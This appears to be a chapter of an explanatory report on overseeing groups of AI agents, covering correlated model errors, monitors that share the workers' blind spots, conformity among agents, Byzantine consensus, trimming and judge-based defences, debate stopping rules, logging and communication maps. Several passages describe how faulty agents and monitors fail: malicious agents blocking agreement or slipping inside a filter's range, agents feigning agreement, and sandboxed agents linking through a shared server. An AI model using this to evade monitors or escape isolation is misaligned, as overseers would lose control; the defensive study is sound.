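The obvious remedy for a shared model is to use models from different companies, but these may have learned from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The answers came from two public collections, one from Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, and one from Stanford's Helm project, with 71 models and 14,042 questions. Models picking at random among the wrong options would match 12.7% of the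 time on the Hugging Face questions and 33.3% on Helm's, but the actual rates were 42.3% and 60%.

Sharing a developer increased agreement by only 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2.2 points on Helm's. Sharing an architecture, which Kim and colleagues could check only for the Hugging Face models, added 7.6 points. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when different companies had built them.

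Random choice is a weak baseline, because exam writers include tempting wrong options. This hardly matters for a vote, since nine agents that pick the same wrong option will outvote those that answer correctly, whatever their reason for picking it. Mistakes in the answer key are a more serious objection. Good models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong, and this could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared error. An operator also cannot use the 60% as ρ in the formula for effective votes, because it measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, while ρ depends on how often both are wrong on the same question.

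Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that takes both into account. They calculate how often two models would agree if each answered according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. They then compare this with the agreement expected of two independent models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

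A similarity of 0 means the models are no more alike than independent ones. The correction for accuracy matters because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

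Both studies cover only models from mid-2025 or earlier, and current models could be more alike or less. But the studies used different measures and still agree that buying agents from several companies doesn't make their errors independent, and that doing so may help least with the most capable models.

### A monitor that makes the same mistakes

Review by a second agent is a consensus check with two members, so shared errors weaken it in the same way. Suppose one agent answers the battery question and another checks it, each with a 20% error rate. If their errors are independent, the checker's agreement lowers the chance that the answer is wrong from 20% to 6%. With the footnote fault, agreement lowers that chance only to 12%, and it stays at 12% if seven more agents also agree.

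Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong. Some graders gave especially inflated scores to models from their own company.

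Goel and colleagues set up a more realistic review, in which nine models judged 39 others' written answers to difficult exam questions using only their own knowledge. Qwen2.5-72B judged that its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B was right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, they scored 41% and 51%. On average, the scores a judge gave had a correlation of 0.84 with how similar the judged models were to it. This is partly because better models resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. Using a different model as the reviewer therefore doesn't remove the bias if that model makes similar mistakes.

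These judges could not look anything up. A checker that opens the catalogue or runs the code has its own evidence and should do better, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that checking an answer is sometimes easier than producing it. The figures also don't transfer directly to a monitor that looks for forbidden actions, since that is a different task from grading exam answers. Still, an operator who uses one model both to do the work and to monitor it should expect some of the same blind spots in both roles.

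### Agents that see one another's answers

Discussion can make errors correlated even if they were independent to begin with. *LLMs Trust Their Own*, by Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), adapts an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people judging the length of a line went along with a group's obviously wrong answer about 32% of the time. Soffer and colleagues gave 12 open-weight models (which anyone can download) questions from nine sets, along with the same wrong answer from seven supposed participants. The models abandoned their own answer for the group's in 13.3% of trials. When the researchers told the models to reason before answering, the rate was 6.7%.

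Conformity also depended on how the participants were labelled. It averaged 16.7% when they were described as members of the model's own group and 7.6% when they were described as outsiders. Even meaningless labels had an effect, with models assigned to "Group Blue" following a wrong majority from "Group Green" only 4.2% of the time. The models were discounting the source without checking the answer, so this resistance doesn't show good judgement. Conformity rose to 19.6% when the majority was described as "safety-aligned", although that majority was just as wrong.

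The most worrying result for oversight is that one correct participant from the same group as the majority made almost no difference to the models' conformity. When the majority belonged to the model's own group and the correct participant was an outsider, conformity rose to 21.4%. In Asch's experiment, a single person who gave the right answer reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Most of the effects in the models disappeared when they reasoned before answering, and other experiments that Soffer and colleagues cite gave mixed results on whether one ally helps. Even so, operators can't assume that a single honest agent will protect the others as an honest person would in a group of people.

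Agents that give in to a majority may not have been persuaded. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports an experiment on four models that read their internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. When the researchers hid agents' earlier answers from them, those that went along with the majority still represented the premise behind their original answer. This was true for all four models. Hiding the earlier answer also changed how often agents gave in, with the rate rising from 8% to 89% for one small model, Qwen3.5-4B. A final vote count can therefore overstate how many agents the discussion has convinced.

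*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) finds that groups of agents do better when members switch to a majority answer that improves on their own, and worse when they switch to an inferior one. A single switch can decide whether the group gains anything from working together. But the benefits of discussion may be small. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites work by Choi and colleagues, who found no significant difference in accuracy between debate and independent answering when they combined the answers in the same way.

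### Blind votes, mixed models and test cases

The simplest protection against conformity is to collect each agent's answer before it sees any of the others, as Soffer and colleagues recommend. A vote alone is not enough. Reid and colleagues point out that the same pressure arises if agents can see how others have voted. The operator should keep the blind answers and, given the results of *Silent Dissent*, show each agent its own answer during any later discussion. If a 5–4 split becomes 9–0 after the agents talk, the operator knows that four agents changed their minds and can ask what new evidence they received.

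Blind voting takes more work because every agent has to do the whole task, and it works poorly for a team whose members hold different information. It also requires real isolation, which OpenAI failed to achieve in July 2026. Blind voting would not help the nine agents in the catalogue example, because their errors come from a shared model.

Mixing model families probably solves only part of the problem of agents sharing a model, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The operator also has to maintain several systems and may have to include weaker models to get real variety. A mixed group can still fail together if all its members read the same faulty catalogue, so the operator may gain more by giving the agents different sources.

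Recording dissent takes little effort and preserves information that a majority verdict leaves out, but reading the dissents takes more. In the catalogue example, nine out of ten reports from a lone dissenter would be false alarms. A reviewer who examined every split vote would have to look at 68% of the catalogues and would still miss 38% of the majority's errors, because all nine agents agree in those cases.

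To find those errors, the operator needs cases whose answers are already known. It can add catalogues that a person has already checked to the agents' ordinary work and see how the group votes. If the nine agents erred independently, all nine would be wrong about once in two million catalogues, but with the footnote fault they would all be wrong about once in 26. With that fault present, an operator who included 60 test catalogues would have a 91% chance of seeing at least one unanimous mistake, and even one would be enough to reject the assumption of independence.

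The test works only if the known cases resemble the real ones. If nobody thinks to include catalogues with footnotes, the agents will pass and the operator will be falsely reassured. Having people check a random sample of real cases afterwards avoids this problem, but it takes more skilled labour, and for some tasks nobody can establish the right answer at a reasonable cost. The operator must also make sure agents can't recognise the test cases.

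### Examining where the reasoning diverges

When agents disagree, a reviewer can compare their arguments instead of counting their votes. Yang and colleagues built a system called AgentAuditor that does this automatically:

1. It divides each agent's written reasoning into short steps, each containing roughly one claim or calculation.
2. It merges the agents' steps into a tree. Steps that are similar in meaning share a branch, and a step that differs enough starts a new one.
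3. At each point where the tree splits, it collects the shared steps before the split and the next few steps on each branch.
4. A language model, the auditor, chooses the branch with the better reasoning. It checks the facts and arithmetic, the logic, the limits set by the question, and any assumptions the agents have introduced. The instructions tell it to ignore popularity, though it can see how many agents support each branch.
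5. The system follows the chosen branch to the next split and continues until it reaches an answer. It can also keep several branches open and compare their final answers, in case an early choice was wrong.

In one of the test problems, six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has eight, so the answer is three of each. One agent added the two kinds of slices together, although the pizzas are cut into different numbers of slices. Another counted a seventh person, Kate, who appears in the problem but is not one of the eaters. The third agent was right but lost the vote, and AgentAuditor chose that agent's answer by comparing the steps where the three solutions diverged.

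Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor on examples in which a right and a wrong branch competed, varying which had more support so that popularity was not a reliable clue. They tested the system on school and competition mathematics and general knowledge, using teams of three agents running on small models. Averaged over four ways of organising the team, the system was right about 3.2 percentage points more often than a majority vote. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy for debating agents rose from 83.5% to 87.4%. With the strongest model they tried, where the vote was already right at least 92% of the time, the gain on GSM8K was only 0.4 to 0.7 points.

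The improvement comes from cases in which the majority is wrong and a minority is right. AgentAuditor chose the right answer in 65% of those cases on GSM8K and in 82% on AMC, a set of competition problems. When the majority was right, it changed the answer from right to wrong in 2.7% of cases on GSM8K and 8.3% on AMC. It used 973 tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per question, little more than half as many as an ordinary AI judge that reads all the solutions in full. A majority vote uses none. In most tests, the auditor belonged to the same family of models as the agents, so it may share some of their blind spots.

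AgentAuditor can't help when no agent has found the right answer. This happened in 83% of the cases where the majority was wrong on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, and in 76% of those cases on the trivia set TriviaQA. AgentAuditor also has nothing to compare when all the agents agree. The three agents gave the same answer to 40% of the MuSiQue questions, and only 38% of those unanimous answers were right, compared with 77% on TriviaQA. The agents were small models, and the scoring accepted only listed forms of each answer, so it may have rejected some correct answers that were worded differently. Even so, these figures show that unanimity can be weak evidence of a correct answer in actual tests.

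Unanimous answers may therefore deserve more outside checking than they usually get. In Krishnamaneni's model with the 90% fault, an operator can send about a quarter of the cases to a separate verifier that is wrong 2% of the time. Checking the closest votes first leaves an overall error of 10.0%, compared with 9.4% when cases are checked at random. The error falls to 6.7% if the operator chooses the cases where a check is expected to remove the most error, which means starting with the unanimous votes. The operator needs some cases with known answers to work out that order, and the verifier must not have the same fault as the agents. For the version with the 80% fault, Krishnamaneni also modelled a verifier that was always wrong when the fault occurred. Checking every case with that verifier left 11.8% of the verdicts wrong, compared with 11.6% without any checks.

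## Whether agents can reach agreement when some are faulty

A group of agents sometimes needs to agree because its members are about to act on the same decision, even though agreement may be weak evidence that an answer is right. Suppose four of the transport department's agents are preparing a depot for the electric buses and must settle how many weeks the building work will take. One agent books the delivery of the buses, another hires electricians, another schedules driver training, and the last ends the lease on the diesel buses. If they plan around different completion dates, the lease may end before the new buses can run, even if every agent's estimate was sensible.

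### Agreement, validity and termination

Computer scientists call this the consensus problem. Lecture slides from the University of Rochester, *The Impossibility of Asynchronous Consensus*, give three conditions for solving it:

- Agreement: all correct members decide on the same value.
- Validity: a correct member proposed that value.
- Termination: every correct member decides in finite time.

A "correct" member is one that follows the rules, whether or not its estimate is accurate.

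Each condition can fail while the other two hold. If every agent keeps its first estimate, all four decide immediately on values that correct members proposed, but they don't agree. If every agent always answers "26 weeks", they agree immediately on a number unrelated to their estimates. If they wait until all four propose the same number, they will never act on conflicting or invented dates, but they may never reach a decision.

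A group that never decides is easy to notice. Disagreement shows up when someone compares the agents' bookings. A validity failure is harder to detect because the group still finishes on time with a single answer. Monitors can trace that answer to a faulty member only if they have a record of the original estimates. Even a valid answer can be wrong, since a non-faulty member can propose a bad estimate.

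### The Byzantine generals

A Byzantine agent is a group member that may behave arbitrarily, including by sending different messages to different members. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around an enemy city who communicate only by messenger, some of whom are traitors. One general, the commander, sends an order to the others, his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order he sent.

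If one of three generals may be a traitor, they can't guarantee that loyal lieutenants will act alike and obey a loyal commander. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Lieutenant 2 may be lying about a loyal commander, in which case Lieutenant 1 must attack, or the commander may be a traitor who gave the two lieutenants different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages either way, so he must attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A traitorous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack while the other retreats.

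Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders he knows about. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, the two loyal lieutenants each count two true orders against one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on his orders accurately, so they all have the same three orders and make the same decision.

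In general, a group of N members can tolerate B faulty ones only if N ≥ 3B + 1. Tolerating one faulty member requires at least four members, and tolerating five requires at least 16. To prove the bound, Lamport and colleagues suppose that some procedure lets a group of 3B members tolerate B traitors. Three generals could then use the procedure by each simulating a third of the group. A single traitor would control at most B of the simulated members, so the procedure would also solve the problem for three generals, which is impossible. Engineers had generally assumed that three computers could tolerate a fault in one of them until *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed that they can't.

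The bound limits how many members may be faulty, whatever the cause. If all four depot agents run on the same model, a single confusing document could make them all faulty at once.

### Messages, signatures and time limits

Lamport and colleagues assume that the system delivers every message correctly, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can tell when a message has failed to arrive. Groups of AI agents don't always meet these assumptions. Many of the OpenAI agents that exchanged notes in 2026 logged in to the server with the same credentials, so nobody could tell from the login alone who had written a note. Where one agent can post under several names, an operator can't work out how many faulty members the group can tolerate from a count of its members.

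Signatures make the problem easier. If nobody can forge or alter a signed order, the lieutenants can catch a commander who signs both "attack" and "retreat" by comparing the orders they received. Three generals can then cope with one traitor, and loyal lieutenants can agree on an order however many traitors there are. But a signature only proves who sent a message, so a group that decides by majority vote still needs more honest members than faulty ones.

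Members can detect a missing message only by setting a time limit, which requires a limit on how slow an honest member can be. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that without such a limit, no deterministic procedure can guarantee a decision if even one member might stop working, even if no member lies. The others cannot tell whether that member has stopped or is just slow, and the proof constructs a sequence of delays that keeps both possible decisions open forever.

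This matters for agents because one may answer in seconds and another may spend an hour running tests. An operator can set a deadline and carry on without any agent that misses it. The group then treats a slow honest agent as a faulty one, so it can tolerate fewer agents that are actually faulty.

### Trimming extreme values

When the group has to agree on a number, members can protect themselves from faulty agents by ignoring extreme proposals. Say the four agents estimate that the building work will take 10, 12, 14 and 100 weeks, and that at most one of them is faulty. The ordinary average is 34 weeks. If each agent drops the highest and lowest numbers and averages the other two, the result is 13 weeks.

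The trimmed average always lies within the range of the honest estimates. If the faulty number is the highest or lowest, the agents drop it. Otherwise, it lies between two honest estimates, so it can't move the average outside their range. This is a looser kind of validity than before, since nobody proposed 13 weeks.

Trimming also helps when the faulty agent gives each member a different number. Suppose the honest agents hold 10, 12 and 14, and the faulty one tries to keep them apart:

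| Honest agent's estimate | Number it gets from the faulty agent | Its trimmed average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 13 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 14 | 0 | 11 |

The honest agents still disagree, but the gap between them has shrunk from four weeks to two. When one of four agents is faulty, every round at least halves the gap, so after five rounds it is at most an eighth of a week. Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1986), in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, studied this version of the problem, in which agents start with arbitrary numbers and only need to finish close together.

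Two faulty agents can defeat trimming. If the proposals are 10, 12, 100 and 100, the agents drop the 10 and one 100, and settle on 56. Even a single faulty agent can shift the result within the range of the honest proposals, to 11 by proposing a very low number or to 13 by proposing a very high one. Trimming can also discard the only accurate estimate. If only the fourth agent has read that the electricity company needs almost two years to lay a new cable, the other three drop its estimate and settle on 13 weeks.

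### Small models often fail to settle on a number

Classical procedures specify exactly what each member does with the messages it receives, whereas groups of language models usually get instructions in ordinary language and work out the rest by talking. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether this is enough for them to reach agreement. Each agent started with a random whole number between 0 and 50. In every round it sent all the others a proposal with a short justification, then voted to stop or continue. A run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all the honest agents finished with the same number and one of them had started with it.

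No agent had any reason to prefer one number over another, so this was about the easiest kind of agreement task. If all the agents are honest, a rule such as "adopt the lowest number anyone has proposed" solves it after one exchange. Yet only 41.6% of the 600 runs without faulty agents succeeded. Groups running on Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs and those on the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of 16.

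Warning the agents that some members might be malicious also lowered the success rate. In runs where every agent was honest, the larger model succeeded 75.4% of the time without the warning and 59.1% with it.

Berdoz and colleagues then put between one and four faulty agents into a group of eight honest ones, all running on Qwen3-14B. Even one faulty agent made the success rate collapse. Most of the failed runs reached the 50-round limit, and the groups rarely settled on a bad number, so the faulty agents mainly prevented termination. They did this even though they had to send everyone the same message, which made them weaker than the traitors in the generals problem. They also couldn't block the vote to stop, because the eight honest agents had enough votes to end the game on their own in every group.

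Inconsistent instructions may be partly to blame. The version that mentioned malicious agents told honest ones in one place that *all* agents had to propose the same number to win, but elsewhere required this only of the honest agents. A single disruptive agent can prevent full agreement indefinitely, so an honest agent that followed the stricter wording would have had no reason to stop.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest agents on Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model. The classical bound allows up to seven faulty agents in such a group, but the groups often failed with numbers well below that. With six faulty agents, no run succeeded, whether the game lasted 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

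These failures are consistent with the theory. The bound N ≥ 3B + 1 means that a working procedure exists, but the honest agents weren't following one. Their instructions were to move towards the bulk of the other proposals, and each agent decided for itself what that meant.

Anand and Pappas then had software trim the proposals before the agents saw them, removing as many from each end as there were faulty agents. The model still chose its next number freely. The success rate rose from 10% to 100% with two faulty agents and from 30% to 100% with four, in tests of ten runs each. When the software always removed six numbers from each end, every run succeeded with zero, two or four faulty agents. Without trimming, even the groups with no faulty agents in that test had succeeded only 60% of the time. Trimming six from each end of 15 proposals leaves at most three, all near the middle, which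 probably makes it much easier for a weak model to identify the number the group is converging on.

The faulty agents in this experiment were easy for the filter to stop. Their instructions were to push towards the top or bottom of the range, which is what trimming removes, and nobody told them about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an agent proposing numbers inside the honest range could get past it. Anand and Pappas also counted a run as successful whenever the honest agents ended with equal numbers, regardless of where the number came from. In a network where not every agent could hear every other, the groups already did well without trimming, and the filter added little.

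Neither study used a frontier model. The models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and the jump from 15.8% to 67.4% between the two Qwen models suggests that more capable ones could do much better. These failure rates are therefore a poor guide to the agents that large AI companies run in late 2026. The difference between prompting agents to agree and giving them a procedure probably applies to them too. Even if a stronger model succeeds in every test, it could still fail against a faulty member that tries something new.

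### Judging answers instead of counting them

Agents mostly need to agree on things that aren't numbers, such as paragraphs or proofs, which software cannot sort from lowest to highest. One workaround is to have agents score each other's answers and discard those with the worst scores. The outcome then depends heavily on which agents do the scoring.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, put four honest agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent frontier model, in a group with three faulty ones and gave them competition mathematics problems. The faulty agents gave answers from a weak model and claimed complete confidence in them. Before any discussion, the honest agents got every problem right. When the group trusted each agent's reported confidence, the honest agents' accuracy fell to 10%.

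Lee and colleagues propose a method in which each agent scores the answers it receives and ignores the senders' claims about them. The agent discards up to three answers that it scores below its own, then revises its answer using the rest. The honest agents were still right 93% of the time after six rounds, even though three of the group's seven members were faulty. The classical bound would require ten members to tolerate three faulty ones. That bound assumes that members can't judge from a message's content whether it is true, but an agent that can check a proof often can.

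Even so, the honest agents would have done better without discussion, since they began at 100%. The method also takes many model calls, 91 for seven agents over six rounds. It fails if an agent is confidently wrong, because that agent will give correct answers low scores and discard them. Lee and colleagues tried only one kind of attack, on groups of seven and nine agents.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system in which some agents write answers and others judge them. Jo and Park designed it as an alternative to a quorum vote, in which a leader proposes one answer and the group accepts it if enough members vote for it. A mediocre answer can win such a vote. If each of nine agents votes for its own answer and any better one, the fifth-best answer gets a majority of five votes, from its author and the four agents with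 worse answers.

DecentLLMs has no leader. Several workers answer the question independently, and every evaluator scores every answer on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. The system combines the evaluators' scores for each answer by taking their geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. With a single criterion, this would be the ordinary median. The system then selects the answer with the best combined score. A faulty evaluator that gives a bad answer full marks moves the geometric median much less than it would move an average.

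On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times, compared with 64 for a two-thirds quorum and 50 for a simple majority. Jo and Park did not run the quorum and majority votes, but assumed that the leader would always propose the lowest-ranked answer that could still pass, so those two scores are close to the worst case. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach a decision however many agents were faulty. The systems with leaders took longer with each faulty agent, because Jo and Park also assumed that the faulty agents would always lead first.

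In one example with eight honest evaluators, the system chose an honest worker's answer when up to six faulty evaluators joined them, but chose the faulty worker's answer when a seventh joined. The system can tolerate faults in nearly half the group because it uses signed messages and a broadcast method that stops an agent from sending different scores to different members. The faulty answers were also easy to recognise, since they contained advertisements and altered figures.

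The honest evaluators' mistakes were a bigger problem. In the same example, they gave a wrong answer a combined score of 83 out of 100 and a right answer only 56. The geometric median limits the influence of a dishonest minority, but it doesn't correct errors that most of the evaluators share.

### Deciding when to stop a debate

A natural rule for ending a debate is to stop once the agents have converged. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) adapts a statistical test that Abraham Wald developed for deciding when to stop collecting data. After each round, a language model judge reads the agents' latest positions and scores how closely they agree from 0 to 1. The method calculates how many times more likely that score would be in a debate that has usefully converged than in one that hasn't, and adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total. At the usual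 setting, the debate stops with a consensus when the total reaches 2.94, and stops without one when it falls to −2.94. If neither has happened after eight rounds, the debate stops anyway.

With one set of assumptions about the scores, a score of 0.85 adds 4.71 to the total, which ends the debate after one round. A score of 0.20 subtracts 3.93 and ends the debate without a consensus. Scores near 0.55 barely change the total, so the agents continue debating.

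Morandi's best results come from a simulation that used no language model. The simulation drew random scores from one of two assumed distributions, and the rule correctly identified which one about 98% of the time, after an average of 2.4 rounds instead of a fixed five. Morandi had chosen the distributions so that the number of rounds would match a planned target.

The real test used 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 200 multiple-choice questions on many subjects from MMLU. The three agents ran on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.6 was also the judge.

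| Questions | Method | Accuracy | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | One vote, no debate | 99.0% | 3 |
| GSM8K | Five rounds | 99.0% | 15 |
| GSM8K | Stopping rule | 97.0% | 4 |
| MMLU | One vote, no debate | 94.4% | 3 |
| MMLU | Five rounds | 93.8% | 15 |
| MMLU | Stopping rule | 94.2% | 32 |

None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant. On GSM8K, the rule usually stopped the agents after one round. On MMLU, they ran to the eight-round limit for 99.5% of questions, because the judge's scores didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. On the 40 practice questions Morandi used to set up the rule, the average score was 0.93 when the agents had converged on the right answer and 0.95 when they had converged on a wrong one. These agents get so few questions wrong that the second figure probably rests on only two or three questions, but it is consistent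 with the judge scoring whether the agents agreed, which they did just as closely when they were wrong.

Morandi's rule handled this well only because its setup included comparing the scores with known answers. An operator who stopped every debate at a score of 0.85 would have ended most of the MMLU debates almost immediately, including those heading for a wrong answer. Convergence is a reasonable sign that further discussion won't change much, but not that the answer is correct. Morandi also did not test the rule against a faulty agent, which could try to end a debate early by making a wrong answer look like a consensus.

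### What to log and when to ask a person

The final answer leaves out most of what an overseer needs to know about how a group reached it. A monitor should therefore keep each agent's first proposal, every later proposal and vote to stop, and the messages the agent received in between. The first proposals let the monitor check validity. For example, if the depot agents settle on 40 weeks when none of them first proposed more than 14, an overseer should investigate where the 40 came from.

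The number of rounds is useful mainly when compared with similar decisions. If a question that usually takes two rounds takes nine, it may be harder than usual, or a member may be obstructing the group. Vote changes are more informative, especially if the log records whether the agent had just seen new evidence or only the other agents' votes.

The monitor should watch closely for late reversals. If three agents hold to 12 weeks for several rounds and all switch to 40 just before the deadline, a judge that reads only the latest positions will report excellent agreement. The monitor should also compare the copies of each message that different members received, because two versions of the same message from one sender are strong evidence of a fault.

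The log should record runs that reach their round limit separately. Morandi distinguishes debates that ran out of rounds from those that met the rule's test for not converging, and recommends sending the second kind to a stronger model or a person. Running out of rounds is weak evidence of an attack, since even the better of the two models that Berdoz and colleagues tested failed in about a third of runs with no faulty agents. An operator who referred every such failure to a person would soon overwhelm that person. It makes more sense to give the agents a fixed procedure first, such as trimming, then measure how often honest groups still fail and investigate timeouts above that rate.

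A person should take over when the group reaches its round limit on an important decision, when an agent reverses its position late without new evidence, or when one sender has given members different messages. Allowing more rounds is a poor substitute, because the groups that Anand and Pappas tested with six faulty agents did no better with 30 rounds than with 10. If agents disagree about a fact that can be looked up, a person or an agent with access to the source should check it before the others outvote the dissenter. The operator also has to decide in advance what happens while the group waits. In the Byzantine generals problem, the lieutenants retreat if no order arrives, and the depot agents could leave the diesel lease in place until someone confirms the date.

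## Who communicates with whom: intended, observed and effective topology

An overseer who wants to log every message an agent receives first has to know all the ways a message can reach that agent. A communication graph maps these routes. Its nodes are the agents and the stores they use, such as files, databases and message boards. A link runs from one agent to another, from an agent to a store it writes to, or from a store to an agent that reads it. Each link has a direction, a time and a volume.

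The direction of a link is easy to get wrong because papers record it differently. Researchers usually write a graph as an adjacency matrix, a table of zeros and ones with a row and a column for every agent. In *Dynamic Generation of Multi LLM Agents Communication Topologies with Graph Diffusion Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a 1 in row 3, column 5 means that agent 3 can send messages to agent 5. In *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), it means that agent 3 receives what agent 5 writes. An overseer who merged two such matrices without checking would reverse every link in one of them, and could mistake an agent that reads everything for one that instructs everybody.

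The map needs times because a message can only influence what happens after it is sent. If the planner in the bus team writes to the checker at 9:50 and hears from a worker at 10:00, a map without times shows a route from the worker to the checker, although the worker's message came too late to reach the checker that way. Volume, meaning the number of messages or the amount of text, helps an overseer notice changes but is a poor guide to importance, since a one-word approval can release a payment while a long status report goes unread.

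### Three maps of the same team

The intended topology consists of the links that designers permit, the observed topology of the links that logs record, and the effective topology of the links through which influence really passes. In the bus team, where a planner directs one worker on prices and another on charging, all three maps could differ:

| Link | Intended | In the message log | Effective |
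|---|---|---|---|
| The planner sends the price worker instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The price worker sends its draft straight to the checker | No | Yes | Yes |
| The planner sends the checker a style guide | Yes | Yes | No, the verdict would be the same without it |
| The charging worker's guess reaches the price worker through the notes file | No | No | Yes |

Comparing the intended map with the observed one shows that the draft bypassed the planner, which may be a sensible shortcut. If the checker makes a mistake, comparing the observed map with the effective one rules out the style guide as a cause. The notes file is the hardest to find because it appears in neither the design nor the message log.

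The intended map can also change. Jiang and colleagues built a system that generates a new graph for each task, with a short exchange for a simple question and a richer network for a software project. Anyone running such a system has to save the graph with every run to be able to compare the logs with it. Maps can also go out of date. In their survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a facility that changes operator while a saved plan still names the old one, so a notice could go to the wrong company.

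### What a monitor can see in each arrangement

Most designed groups use one of a few standard arrangements or a mixture of them. For a group of 12 agents, they compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Directed links | What a monitor can see | Where one fault can spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 11 | Each hand-off in order, and so the step at which a figure changed | To every later agent, but no earlier one |
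| Star | 22 | All the traffic, from the hub | From the hub to everyone, from any other agent only if the hub passes it on |
| Layered (three layers of four) | 32 | The traffic between layers, spread over 16 links at each stage | To all four agents in the next layer, and then onward |
| All-to-all | 132 | All the traffic, but only by collecting it from every agent | To everyone in one step |
| Shared pool | 12 attachments for reading and writing | Everything, if the store keeps old versions and records who read them | To any agent that reads the pool, including agents that start later |

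A star is convenient to monitor because every message passes through one agent, but this also makes the group very vulnerable to a fault in that agent. *Topology Matters* (2025) describes a variant, the star-ring, in which the outer agents are also linked to their neighbours. In a group of 12, this adds 11 two-way links that bypass the hub. A monitor that watched only the hub would miss the messages sent over those links and record a fall in traffic, which could be mistaken for the agents having less to discuss.

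In a chain of 12 agents, only an agent's position limits how far its fault can spread. A fault in the first agent can reach the other 11, while a fault in the last can reach none, and the average over all positions is 5.5. A shared pool is unusual because a fault can remain in it after the agent that caused it is gone.

### A store that connects 1,200 agents

Among 1,200 agents there are 1,200 × 1,199 = 1,438,800 possible directed links. If every agent can read and write one shared store, 1,200 connections to that store let any agent reach any other in two steps, a write and a read. An operator could block all 1.4 million direct links and every agent could still reach every other through the store. OpenAI's sandboxed agents were in this position in 2026, when they were supposed to have no links but shared a package server.

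A map of formal message calls misses such a store because the software logs a saved file as a file operation without a recipient, whereas it logs a message call with both a sender and a recipient. The agent that eventually reads the file may not have started running when the file is saved. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) counts a shared environment among the parts of an agent system, but treats communication as taking place through explicit messages. That is reasonable for comparing designs, but a monitor that relied on the same definition would miss anything one agent left in the environment for another.

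Biologists use the term stigmergy for coordination through traces left in the environment. An ant that lays a scent trail does not need to know which ants will follow it. Language models can leave much more detailed traces. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists shared memory and searchable document collections, alongside messages, as ways errors spread, especially when agents store unverified claims and reuse them.

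An overseer should therefore start by listing everything that each agent can read from or write to. Anything that one agent can write to and another can read is a possible link, whatever its official purpose. Suppose three agents can update the transport department's price database, and 200 agents, including those three, can read it. The database creates 3 × 199 = 597 possible directed links, none of which would appear in a log of messages. The list should also include things that people don't usually think of as messages, such as calendars, error reports and saved copies of software.

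An inventory overstates how connected a group is, because most agents never open most of the files they have permission to open. Access logs narrow the inventory by showing which agents read a file after another agent changed it. Xie and colleagues suggest building the graph from logs of message routing or context inclusion. Context inclusion logs record the text in a model's context when it writes. They can capture a sentence from a notes file as well as one from a message, although someone still has to find out who wrote it. The operator has to repeat the inventory as agents create files and gain permissions.

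### Hubs, teams and delegation chains that nobody specified

A hub is an agent with many more links than most. A team is a set of agents that communicate mainly with one another, and a delegation chain forms when an agent passes on part of a task that another agent gave it. Designers often specify these structures, but the structures can also develop when agents choose whom to contact. An agent that gives a useful answer may receive more questions, from which it learns more about everyone's work, making its next answer more useful. On OpenAI's message board in July 2026, one agent sent about a tenth of the assignments, although it joined about ten hours after the board opened.

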